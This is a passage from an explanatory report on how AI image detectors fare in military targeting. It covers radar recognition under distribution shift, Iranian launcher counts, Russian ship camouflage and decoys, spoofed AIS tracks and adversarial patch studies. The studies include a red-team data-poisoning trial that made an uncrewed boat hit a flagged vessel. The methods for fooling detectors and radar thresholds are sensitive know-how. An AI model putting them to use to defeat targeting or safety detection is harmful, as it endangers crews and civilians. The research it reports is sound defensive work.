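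Switching to another radar band reduced accuracy only slightly, while a new viewpoint or new terrain removed most of it. When Shaya repeated the terrain test with a different training recipe, the network scored 96.8% on fresh images from the terrain it had trained on and 22.8% on new terrain. A shortage of training images therefore can't explain much of the drop. Hiding the background raised the score on new terrain to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors, but the network still misidentified more than two thirds of the vehicles.

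Pretraining on a larger collection of radar images did not solve the problem either. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background even more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs did, and it scored 16.8% on new terrain.

These results probably exaggerate how often software would confuse a launcher with a small car, because the networks had to choose among 40 types, many of them similar. They are a better guide to how often it would confuse a launcher with another long, heavy vehicle, as allied aircrews did in Iraq. They don't give a false-positive rate for launchers, since neither collection includes a launcher.

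Recognition can also suffer when the training images show some vehicle types from fewer angles than others. In one of Shaya's tests, the network had images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, but images of the other ten only at 15. It recognised those ten 9% of the time at 60 degrees, compared with 22% when it had no images of any type at that angle. It labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types. An air force could easily have pictures of common lorries from every side but only a few of an enemy launcher, and its software might then confidently label the launcher as a lorry.

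A high confidence score is weak evidence that a detection is correct. Military Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the system had been trained on the wrong data. Shaya suggests that the software compare the angle of each new image with the angles in its library and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This check would be easy to add because the operator already knows the angle, but it would not help with unfamiliar terrain.

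### Launcher counts in Yemen and Iran

There is little evidence from Yemen. US forces attacked Houthi launchers there in 2024 and 2025, and Maven helped find some of those hit in February 2024. Judging the search would require knowing how many launchers the Houthis had at the start and how many survived. *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues at CNN, offers only a comparison. Its sources on US intelligence said that Iranian crews had succeeded in firing and then moving, which made their launchers as difficult to track as those of the Houthis.

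There are more figures for Iran, but they often conflict. After the 12-day war of June 2025, the Israeli military said it had destroyed some 200 launchers, roughly half of Iran's total, according to Ynetnews' *Iran airs new footage of Israeli strikes from 12-day war*. The Insider puts the official Israeli estimate at 100 to 150 launchers, or 50–60% of a total of 200 to 250. It also reports visual evidence for only 60 and an alternative estimate of 20. Some strikes may have succeeded without producing public footage, so the true number could be higher than 60.

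The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Within days, Admiral Brad Cooper, the top US commander in the Middle East, said that forces were hunting "the last remaining ballistic missile launchers", as Israel Hayom's *Iran's missile cities turn into death traps as US, Israel hunt launchers* (2026) reports. Later estimates varied widely:

| Date in 2026 | Estimate by | Launchers | What the figure covers |
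|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Israeli military | about two thirds destroyed | little change after a week of heavy strikes |
| March | Israel | about 60% of 470 destroyed or disabled | includes launchers that Iran might repair |
| early April | US intelligence | about half intact | may include buried launchers |
| early April | Israeli military | 20–25% operational | leaves out buried launchers |
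| early May | US intelligence | about 70% still in service | mobile launchers only |

The first figure comes from The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) and the second from QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still intact*. Britzky and colleagues reported both April estimates. The May figure comes from a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). The Washington Post put the share at about 75%, according to the Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*.

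The two April estimates could both be right. If Iran began with 470 launchers, half is 235, while 20–25% is 94 to 118. The difference of roughly 120 to 140 could be launchers that strikes had trapped underground. The Israeli count would be more useful to a commander worried about an attack that night, and the US count to someone planning for the following month, because Iran could dig the launchers out.

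The May figure is harder to reconcile with Israel's claim in March that 60% of the launchers had been destroyed or disabled, which would be 282 of 470. If 70% of the 470 were in service in May, only 141 were out of action, half as many. Iran could have repaired or dug out the other 141, or they could have been decoys. The original total of 470 could also be wrong, and it may include fixed launchers that the May estimate left out. The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributed.

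### Destroying the wrong object, or failing to destroy the right one

An analyst who mistakes a decoy for a launcher makes an identification error, while one who wrongly concludes that a strike destroyed a real launcher makes a damage assessment error. Better detection software might prevent the first kind of error, but it would not show whether a launcher buried under rubble had survived.

Vision errors appear to explain most of the false claims in Iraq, since aircrews had destroyed many of the objects they attacked. In Iran, there is good evidence of errors in damage assessment. The Pentagon was short of bombs that could reach deep bunkers, so it often tried to seal the entrances instead, with mixed results, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* reports that Iranian forces sometimes had launchers working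 again within hours of a strike. By May, Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

Decoys probably misled the attackers too. i24NEWS reported that US intelligence believed many of the sites struck had contained dummies, but it gave no number. Public footage of decoys is unreliable. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) reports that a widely shared video of an inflatable Iranian tank was an AI fake. The video often accompanied claims that Iran had 900,000 dummies.

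The two kinds of error can also make each other worse. If analysts record a destroyed decoy as a launcher and engineers add its picture to the training images, the next version of the software will learn to label decoys as launchers. To prevent this, someone has to check what was hit before engineers use the image, and that is difficult in enemy territory.

Officials have sometimes avoided the counting problem by citing the launch rate. On 19 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iranian ballistic missile attacks on US forces were down 90%. About two weeks later, US intelligence judged that half of Iran's launchers were intact. As in Iraq, the strikes may have kept crews in hiding without destroying most of their launchers.

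The number of targets struck is no better a measure. US and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month, and by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted", according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iran was still attacking US forces in November. A target list can include only what someone has found, so it may run out while many launchers remain hidden.

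Estimates of Iran's missiles have been just as unstable. Ynetnews' *US intelligence* reports that around the start of April, Israeli ministers heard that 300 to 400 ballistic missiles were left. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports that in November US officials put the number of missiles at 1,500 to 2,500, and that another estimate put production capacity at about 50 ballistic missiles a month. At that rate, Iran would have added about 375 in seven and a half months, for a total of 775 at most. The April figure was therefore probably much too low, unless it left out missiles that Iran later recovered or assembled from stored parts.

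### Camouflage

Decoys cause false positives, while camouflage mainly causes misses. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", a recall below 50%, because they are all camouflaged. This is his estimate for frontline targets in general and has no published test behind it, so recall for launchers could be higher or lower. His commercial interest in automatic targeting makes such a low figure more believable.

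Disguising launchers as trucks can cause searchers to miss launchers or mistake ordinary trucks for them. In March 2026 Central Command released video of strikes on Iranian launchers disguised as trucks, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Destroys Iranian Missile Launchers Disguised as Trucks*. The video is evidence that US forces could find some disguised launchers, but it can't show how many they missed or whether they hit any ordinary trucks by mistake.

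Even excellent software can find only launchers that are in view. For a single satellite pass,

share of launchers found = share in view × recall for those in view

If 30% of launchers are outside their tunnels and the software finds half of those, it finds 15% of all launchers. Raising recall to 90% would increase that share to only 27%, because 70% of launchers would still be underground.

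## Painted hulls, decoys and false positions in the Black Sea

Warships can't hide in tunnels, so since 2022, when Ukraine began attacking Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles and explosive boats, the Russian navy has tried to change how its ships and harbours look to cameras, satellites and missiles. Photographs show many of these attempts, but it is seldom clear whether a detector failed, because neither side publishes what its software detected or its operators saw.

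### Ships painted to look shorter

On 19 June 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian frigate with its bow and stern painted black in Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Naval News' *Russian Navy Attempts To Disguise Its Most Powerful Warship In Black Sea* identified it as probably the Admiral Essen. By 9 July Covert Shores' *Russian Navy’s New Deceptive Camouflage To Protect Kalibr-Armed Warships* listed seven ships with similar paint, five of which carry long-range cruise missiles.

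The black paint at each end of the hull reduces its contrast with the Black Sea, which often looks almost black from above. Suppose the water in an image has a brightness of 20, the grey deck 60 and the black paint 25. Software that counts everything above 40 as ship will measure only the grey middle. If the paint covers 20 metres at each end of a 125-metre frigate, the software will measure 85 metres, which is closer to the length of a corvette. It will still detect a ship but may identify the wrong type. Software like that of Castro Traba and colleagues, which rejects a match if two lengths differ by more than 20%, would also treat the frigate before and after painting as two different ships.

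On the Admiral Essen, the paint covered the sides but left the helicopter deck grey, so it was probably meant to confuse the people steering explosive boats by camera. Most of the other ships had dark decks at both ends, which suggests the navy was trying to deceive satellites. Covert Shores thought length was a major cue for commercial software that classifies ships from above. For that reason, Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* suggested that the paint might fool software more easily than an experienced analyst with time to study the image.

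The best evidence that the paint worked is a June 2023 Sentinel-2 image of Novorossiysk, the fleet's other main port, in which Covert Shores judged the camouflage "moderately effective". That is an analyst's opinion, and nobody has published a detector's results on the image. At 10 metres per pixel, the frigate in the example would appear 8 or 9 pixels long instead of about 12.

Paint is much less effective against radar and infrared sensors. The company Satim showed Naval News that its software could tell the painted ships' classes apart in a radar image of Sevastopol. Its quoted accuracy is over 90%, but the test is not described. When Ukrainian explosive boats attacked the patrol ship Sergei Kotov on 4 March 2024, the boats recorded infrared video and someone on a nearby merchant ship filmed the attack with an ordinary camera. Covert Shores' *Russian Navy's Deceptive Camouflage In Black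 Sea Not Effective Against Infrared* compared the two recordings. The ship's black-painted ends were obvious in the ordinary video but unnoticeable in the infrared video.

That is good evidence about infrared but weak evidence about the paint's overall value, because Ukraine has little reason to release footage of a boat that chased the wrong ship. British military intelligence concluded in March 2024 that Russia's deception was unlikely to reduce losses significantly, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *UK Defence Intelligence reports on Russia's failed attempts to disguise aircraft* (2024), but the quoted assessment contains no figures.

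The navy has since tried other patterns. Covert Shores' *Russian Navy Reverts To Dazzle Camouflage To Hide From Drones* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two corvettes at Kronstadt, near St Petersburg, had black bows with large white rectangles, inspired by the dazzle paint of the Second World War. One also had wavy black lines down its side. By September a small anti-submarine ship in the Baltic Fleet had a hull painted like waterfront houses, according to UNN's *The Russians disguised a Baltic Fleet vessel as coastal houses* (2026). Dazzle adds false edges inside the ship's outline, while painted houses blend the outline into the shore. Interia's *Domy malowane na okrętach. Tak Rosja chce zmylić ukraińskie drony* ("Houses painted on warships") found no evidence that such paint deceives modern recognition systems. No public evidence suggests that anyone computed these patterns to defeat a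 particular network.

Unfamiliar paint could still cause detection errors through distribution shift. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL in June 2026 that a person would easily see through the zebra stripes on Russian trucks, but that engineers would have to retrain the software on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern, he said.

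Retraining could also endanger civilians if a detector learns to treat dazzle paint as a sign of a warship. The Insider's *Russian ships in Black Sea use nets, cages, and World War-era camouflage* reports that a Turkish captain photographed the Mechta S, a Russian cargo ship with dazzle-like paint, in Istanbul in August 2026. Such a detector could misidentify that ship as a warship.

### A submarine painted on a pier

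By the end of February 2024, the outline of a submarine had appeared on a pier at Novorossiysk where real submarines dock. British intelligence thought such silhouettes were probably meant to confuse drone operators. The War Zone's *Submarine Decoy Appears On Russian Naval Base Pier* says the outline was more likely meant for another audience, because the long-range drones Ukraine was then known to have flew to fixed coordinates without an operator. Storm Shadow cruise missiles, however, compare an infrared image of the target with stored images near the end of their flight.

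A painted silhouette imitates a target's shape from above, so it could cause a false positive in software that relies on outlines. It is flat, and Militarnyi's *Russians draw outlines of submarines in the port of Novorossiysk* notes that such outlines do not work against radar satellites. The War Zone also doubted that a flat painting would fool an infrared seeker, although the Russians had made this one more convincing by adding a three-dimensional conning tower.

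Activity around a painted silhouette can also show that it is fake. At Kirovske airfield in Crimea, Russian helicopters regularly landed on top of painted fighter jets, according to a British update reported by UNN. Software that compares each image with older ones, as Skylight's radar model does, could also learn to ignore a submarine shape that never leaves its pier.

None of this shows that a weapon ever aimed at a silhouette. A March 2026 image that seemed to show US forces had bombed fighter jets painted on an Iranian airbase is not evidence either, because Islam (2026), in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, found that someone had made it with Google's AI tools.

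### Radar reflectors at the Kerch bridge

Around 29 June 2022, Russia moored two barges covered in radar reflectors beside the bridge that links Crimea to Russia, according to Covert Shores' *Russia Deploys Unusual Decoys To Protect Strategic Bridge To Crimea*. The navy normally uses the barges as targets for missile practice. Militarnyi's *Russia is covering the Crimean Bridge with a decoy ship* describes one as a 45-metre towed hull with reflectors on nine masts.

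A corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles. A radar pulse bounces off each plate in turn and goes back the way it came. For triangular plates, the largest area that the reflector can appear to have on radar is

A = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

where a is the length of the edges that meet at the corner and λ is the radar's wavelength. With one-metre edges and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, 1.5 square metres of metal produces the echo of about 4,650 square metres. Doubling the edges makes the echo 16 times as strong. Raising the detection threshold therefore doesn't remove a decoy like this, since it can be brighter than a real ship.

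A reflector can also hide a ship from CFAR, which sets its detection limit from the pixels around each point. Suppose 1,000 background pixels have a mean brightness of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If the limit is 14 standard deviations above the mean, anything brighter than 38 is detected. Replacing one of those pixels with a reflector of brightness 1,000 raises the standard deviation to about 31 and the limit to about 450, so a ship of brightness 200 goes undetected. Software can guard against this by leaving the brightest pixels out of the background calculation.

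The barges were probably meant to mislead missiles, but Covert Shores considered the effort "in vain" because Ukraine's HIMARS rockets have no radar seekers. The barges left between 5 and 10 September 2022. Naval News reported that Russia had also tried to disrupt satellite imaging with reflector barges, and that observers generally agreed this attempt had failed.

The idea makes more sense against radar-homing anti-ship missiles. In June 2025 Russia placed a target vessel of the same type at the entrance to the Zaliv shipyard in Kerch to draw such missiles away, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Block Zaliv Shipyard Bay with Barges* (2025). Nobody appears to have published evidence that the vessel has diverted a missile.

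### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on top of at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 base, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*. From above, a wing is a smooth shape with long, straight edges. Tyres cover it with dark rings that are missing from most images used to train vision software, and make it look less like the pictures stored in an image-matching missile.

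At a CSIS event in September 2024, Schuyler Moore of Central Command said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. In that remark, Moore described an effect on models but did not name a model, a test or a weapon that missed. Moore was mainly arguing that users should be able to label new images and retrain models themselves, because retraining could take six months and an opponent can replace the tyres with something else the next day.

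Ukraine attacked some of these bombers in June 2025 with small drones smuggled into Russia. Video released by its security service, and examined in The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025), shows drones closing in on Tu-95s with tyres on their wings at the Olenya base. The tyres evidently didn't stop the attack. However, the drones combined autonomous algorithms with manual control, according to Hromadske's *Ukraine's SBU releases drone footage of Spiderweb strikes on Russian strategic aircraft*, so a person may have recognised the bombers, and the video can't show how well software would have done alone.

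### Warships that were somewhere else

There is much stronger evidence of false AIS positions, which deceive without altering any image. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* began with AIS tracks that showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres in February 2021. The Swedish Navy said the positions were false. The analyst Bjorn Bergman found a pattern in the messages that real broadcasts lacked, then searched a worldwide database for it. He found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, almost all American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

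Bergman then looked for Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images that coincided with the tracks and found them for 15 ships from seven countries. None of the ships was where its suspicious track placed it. One false track put the Bruce C. Heezen, a 100-metre US survey ship, in the North Sea, where the radar image showed only two fishing boats, of 35 and 27 metres. Bergman also checked the same vessels when their broadcasts looked normal, and each time the image showed a ship in the right place, so a fault in the matching method is unlikely to explain the mismatches.

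An empty image is stronger evidence for a large ship than for a small one. If a false track leads to open water with no other ship nearby, then

odds of a false track after an empty image = odds before × 1 / (1 − recall)

At a recall of 95%, roughly what Paolo and colleagues measured for ships over 50 metres, one image with no detections multiplies the odds that no ship is there by 20, compared with only 2.5 at a recall of 60%.

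Many of the other suspicious tracks had no satellite image from the right time. One showed the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad, too briefly for any satellite to check. In June 2021, false tracks also showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing to Sevastopol while a live webcam showed them docked in Odesa. Bergman did not establish who made the tracks, and two Russian warships also had suspicious ones. A forger who knew about the telltale pattern could remove it, and satellite images and witnesses would then be the main safeguards.

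Iran may have used the same trick in the Gulf. On 22 November 2026 a supposed Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on tracking sites, and the next day its signal passed the US naval blockade. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), it had no IMO number and no earlier voyages. The tracking service MarineTraffic judged the signal false. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that satellite images showed no such ship making the voyage. At the time, President Trump was threatening to sink Iranian ships that broke the blockade. A patrol sent to find a nonexistent ship might come across a real tanker.

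False positions can also be a side effect of interference with satellite navigation. In March 2026, such interference made ships near the United Arab Emirates appear to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026). In May, about 120 ships appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, seemingly moving at nearly 50 knots. An analyst quoted in Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate* thought Gulf states' own electronic defences were the likely cause.

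Each displaced AIS position produces two errors, a phantom ship at the reported position and an apparent dark vessel at the true one. If 100 ships are all broadcasting and interference shifts 30 of their reported positions far away, software that compares AIS with a satellite image will report 30 dark vessels, although no crew has switched off its transponder.

### What a second sensor adds

Most of these deceptions work on only one kind of sensor. The table shows what each sensor should record, judging from the cases above and how the sensors work.

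| Deception | Ordinary camera | Infrared camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black bow and stern | a shortened ship | a ship of full length | a ship of full length |
| Painted submarine with a mock tower | a submarine | a pier with a small tower | a pier with a small tower |
| Towed reflector barge | a 45-metre barge | a barge without engine heat | very strong echoes |
| False AIS track | empty water | empty water | empty water |

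Requiring two sensors to agree before reporting a target filters out more decoys, but it also makes real ships easier to hide. Suppose a camera mistakes a painted decoy for a ship 80% of the time, radar does so 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will then accept the decoy about 4% of the time. If each sensor normally finds 90% of ships, both detect the same ship 81% of the time. Camouflage that cuts the camera's recall to 50% cuts the joint recall to 45%, even though the radar works as well as before. Accepting a report from either sensor would keep recall at 95% despite the camouflage, but it would let in about 81% of the painted decoys.

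A navy could therefore search with either camera or radar but require the two to agree before it fires. It should also record disagreements, since a ship that measures 85 metres by camera and 125 by radar deserves a closer look.

A decoy built to fool several sensors defeats the rule that they must agree. A full-size metal hull with a heater inside might fool the camera 80% of the time and the radar 80% of the time. If those errors were independent, it would fool both 64% of the time, but the true figure could be close to 80% because the builder designed one object to cause both errors.

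Such realism is possible, at least on land. The Maritime Executive's *China's Newest Target-Practice "Ship" Looks Exactly Like a U.S. Destroyer* (2026) describes a three-dimensional replica in the Taklamakan Desert, with missile hatches, a gun and exhaust stacks, and suggests that a missile's seeker might not tell it from the real ship. China built the replica as a practice target, not a decoy, and there is no public information on whether it reproduces a destroyer's heat or radar echo. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable jet would not be enough, because a decoy also has to imitate a target's signature and daily pattern of activity, according to The War Zone.

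Real equipment can be a convincing decoy. Before the attack on Iran in February 2026, the US parked warplanes in southern Israel to draw attention away from a northern base where Israeli jets were preparing to take off, according to Michigan Public (2026). Even a detector that correctly identified all of those aircraft would have helped to mislead Iran.

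## Patterns designed to defeat a detector, and the Zhousidun dataset

There is no public evidence that anyone computed the Black Sea paint schemes to defeat a particular network, but researchers have computed such patterns in laboratories. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that a computer has adjusted until a detector misses or misclassifies the object carrying it. To a person, the patch looks like a blotchy coloured square, and the ship or car underneath is still obvious. Other patches cause false positives, making a detector report a ship where there is none.

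Most tests are digital, meaning that researchers paste the patch into an image file. In a physical test, they print it, attach it to something and photograph it.

### Why a network reacts to a pattern that people ignore

A detector's confidence score combines small pieces of evidence from thousands of pixels. Training makes the score right for images like those in the training set, but does little to control it for patterns that never appear there.

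In a much simplified detector, the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. If someone randomly brightens or darkens every pixel by one unit, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.1. If each change is chosen to lower the score, the score falls by 10, a hundred times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but many small changes can add up in a similar way. A patch covers only part of the object but can change the pixels there much more.

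People recognise a ship largely by its outline and surroundings. A patch barely changes these, but its pattern can influence a neural network far more than it influences a person. *APRICOT* (2019), an early collection of photographed patches, cites a case in which a computed pattern influenced a classifier more than a real object did.

### Ships seen from above

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, computed patches to defeat three sizes of YOLOv5, a popular family of detectors. They used HRSC2016, a public set of 1,061 overhead images containing 2,976 ships, and tested the patches only digitally. Without a patch, each detector had a recall of 99%.

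| Detector | Recall with a random pattern | Recall with a patch computed for it | Success rate of that patch | Success rate of patches computed for the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-M (largest) | 93% | 43% | 54% | 31–35% |
| YOLOv5-S | 90% | 44% | 49% | 38–42% |
| YOLOv5-N (smallest) | 90% | 36% | 58% | 50% |

Random patterns of the same kind reduced recall by only 6 to 9 percentage points, so covering part of the ship explains little of the loss. The patches also worked fairly well against detectors they had not been computed for, but all three detectors are versions of the same design.

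The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The researchers had full access to each detector when they computed its patch, and they left out the smallest ships. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a patch is small compared with a real ship and may not cover the features a detector relies on.

Printed colours would do little against radar. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes patterns computed to weaken parts of a ship's echo. In 100 test images, the patterns raised the share of ships that a YOLOv5 detector missed from 4% to 41%, and false positives from 0.04 to about 1 per image. This test was digital too, and the software placed each pattern using the dataset's record of where the ships were. At sea, someone would have to transmit a jamming signal that produced the same pattern in the finished image,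 which Zhang and colleagues propose but did not try.

### A red-team exercise on an uncrewed boat

A red team tests a system by attacking it. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) reports such a test on the software of Bauza, an uncrewed Royal Navy experimental boat operated by the University of Plymouth. If Bauza loses contact with its operators, a YOLOv8 detector takes over the lookout, and the boat stops when the detector finds an object on camera. A missed vessel could lead to a collision.

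The evidence on patches comes from a single image of a vessel in rain and waves. The detector reported the vessel with a confidence of 0.57, above its threshold of 0.3, but no longer reported it after the team digitally added a patch to the wheelhouse. The team computed the patch without using the network's weights, which makes the threat more realistic. But they give no success rate and did not test this patch on another detector.

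The exercise also included physical trials at sea of a different attack. The team tampered with the training data so that the detector would misclassify any vessel displaying a particular coloured flag. When the flag came into view, a boat running the tampered software hit the vessel carrying it. This attack requires access to the training data, whereas a patch works on an untampered detector.

### From the screen to the street

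*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares digital patches with printed ones. The detector was YOLOv3, trained on ordinary photographs and then on overhead pictures of cars. For the physical tests, cameras about 40 and 60 metres up recorded three cars in 7,351 video frames. The patches were either on the car's roof or on the ground around it.

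| Patch position | Average precision on screen, random pattern | Average precision on screen, computed patch | Share of normal confidence left in physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20% | 6% | 20–75% |
| Around the car | 27% | 7% | 43–75% |

Without any patch, average precision on screen was 56%. On screen, patches around the car reduced the detector's confidence most, but roof patches generally worked better outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest this is because a roof patch moves with the car, while small errors in placement can spoil a pattern on the ground.

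The physical results show how much confidence the detector lost, but not how much recall it lost, because the study doesn't report how many cars fell below a threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a patch that leaves 25% of the confidence hides the car, while one that leaves 75% does not.

The computed pattern may also account for less of the effect than it seems to. On screen, a random pattern on the roof caused 36 of the 50 points lost. The physical results include no random sheet for comparison, so covering the roof with paper could have caused some of the effect. The table of physical results also cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the paper. The attack assumed full knowledge of YOLOv3, and nobody tested the patches on other detectors.

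### Distance, angle, weather and resolution

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that patches that worked in digital tests were "not effective" when printed and photographed in a desert. The digital and physical tests used different images, so printing may not be the only cause. Further digital tests suggested that the change in scale was a plausible cause.

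The size of the pattern needed is a serious obstacle to hiding a ship from a satellite. If a pattern has to be 20 pixels wide for its details to survive, it would have to be 6 metres wide for a satellite with 30-centimetre pixels. For Sentinel-2, whose pixels are 10 metres across, it would have to be 200 metres wide, which is longer than a destroyer. The roof patches in the car tests measured about one square metre, or roughly an eighth of a car's area from above. Covering the same share of a destroyer would take several hundred square metres.

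Cameras near the water can record finer detail, but only at short range. With the ship's camera described earlier, a one-metre patch is about 18 pixels wide at 100 metres and less than 4 at 500 metres.

A patch's effect also depends on the viewing angle. A patch lying flat on a deck appears shortened to about 17% of its length when the camera is 10 degrees above the horizontal. *APRICOT* found that patches meant to produce a particular false label worked less well at steeper angles. A patch on the side of a hull would be no use against a satellite directly overhead.

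Lighting affects printed patches more than digital ones. In the household-object tests of *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), dimming the scene made little difference, but changes in lighting could make a printed patch unstable, while the digital version worked at every brightness. At sea, in the Plymouth trials, salt and water on the camera housing also appeared to weaken both the flag attack and ordinary detection.

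Bad weather can make a patch seem more effective than it is, because a detector may miss the boat anyway. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, therefore left out images in which the viewing conditions alone hid the boat. The study digitally added patches to pictures of uncrewed attack boats taken from the viewpoint of a shore camera. Severe glare or spray raised the share of boats that the patches hid by up to 22 percentage points, while a rough sea made little difference. Those conditions were simulated, and a real wet lens might blur the patch instead.

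### What the attacker has to know

Reifschneider also varied how much the attacker knew. An attacker with full access to a YOLO11 detector hid 18% of the boats from the small version and 23% from the large one. Patches computed for one version hid 18–29% of the boats from the other. Against RT-DETR, a detector with a different design, they hid only 5–8% in normal conditions and at most 17% in bad ones.

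These percentages are uncertain because each comes from only 33 to 37 images. The 18%, for example, is 6 boats out of 33, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 34%. The difference between related and unrelated detectors is still a reason to be cautious about claims that patches transfer widely. Zhang and colleagues call their radar patterns transferable across architectures, but they tested them only on versions of YOLO. A navy that keeps its detector secret gains some protection, though probably less if it has adapted a popular public model.

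None of the 420 attempts to make an attack boat look like a fishing or pleasure boat succeeded. The attempts reused a few dozen images, so they are weaker evidence than 420 independent trials. An attacker may not need a patch, since they could pack a real fishing boat with explosives. None of these ship studies tested a pattern that makes a harmless boat look hostile.

### Defences and what they cost

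One defence is to include patches in the training images so that the detector learns to resist them. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tried this in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, using images from Bauza and patches that create phantom objects. Adding 197 patches to the training data lowered the detector's average confidence in the phantoms only from 0.50 to 0.43, still above the threshold of 0.3. It also slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images, but the paper gives no figure for the drop.

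Compressing images before the detector processes them can remove some kinds of interference. It worked better than the other defences against faint changes spread over an image, but it can also erase distant boats and buoys. Walter and colleagues consider this loss a bigger problem for a lookout system than the attacks.

Defences often look stronger in tests than they are, because the attacker in the test doesn't know about them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against 13 attacks and found that attacks adapted to a defence could substantially bypass it. They also found that how well a defence located the patch was a poor guide to whether the detector still found the object.

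Choosing the detector that scores best on ordinary images does not protect against patches either. Mei, Lian and colleagues compared 20 detectors on overhead images in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023). YOLOv5 ranked first on clean images and in most kinds of simulated bad weather and noise, but it was not in the top five against two of the four patch attacks. Good results in rain and fog are therefore not enough to show that a detector will withstand patches.

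Comparing the camera with radar could warn a crew of a dirty lens, and it could also catch a patch by raising an alarm when the camera misses a boat that the radar tracks. The 2025 Plymouth system used a cross-check to deal with phantom objects instead. It lowered its confidence in camera detections that radar and AIS did not support, which reduced its confidence in phantom objects to zero. The check was much less effective when the team faked three radar or AIS signals at once, with an average error of 0.69 compared with 0.80 for the undefended detectors. The same rule could also lower the system's confidence in a real wooden boat if radar and AIS did not detect it.

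An alarm for missing camera detections can't catch a disguised boat, because the camera still detects it. Reifschneider therefore also compared the camera's label with the boat's movements. Software flagged a supposed pleasure boat if it approached the protected site faster than nearly all real pleasure boats did. It caught 94–95% of simulated attackers coming straight in at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles. With a second check on speed, the software wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches overall, but 12.3% of those by pleasure boats. A harbour with 200 harmless pleasure boat approaches a day would therefore get about 25 false alarms. The movements came from AIS records with a simulated attack added, so real radar tracks could give different results.

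### A Chinese collection of destroyer images

Someone who can't get an opponent's detector may try to build a substitute, either to attack the detector or to learn what it can do. In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found a dataset called Zhousidun that could be used to build one. It was on Roboflow, a public website for sharing image collections. The name means "Zeus's Shield" and is the Chinese nickname for Aegis, the American combat system that defends warships against aircraft and missiles.

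*Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Zhousidun dataset's 608 images, most of which show American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. Others show Japanese, South Korean and other allied warships. The labels mark the Aegis radar panels and missile launch cells rather than whole ships. The account name suggests that the dataset came from ShanghaiTech University, and the researchers think someone probably published it by accident. They could not establish whether it was a military project, academic research or a student's work.

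The pictures came from news media, military websites and Google Earth. The Berkeley team trained a YOLOv8 detector on 557 of them and tested it on the other 51, then on computer-generated views of one Arleigh Burke destroyer in a moderate sea.

| Test images | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhousidun's own | 0.93 | not given | not given |
| Computer-generated, all views | 0.45 | 87% | 26% |
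| Computer-generated, from an angle | 0.49 | 86% | 31% |
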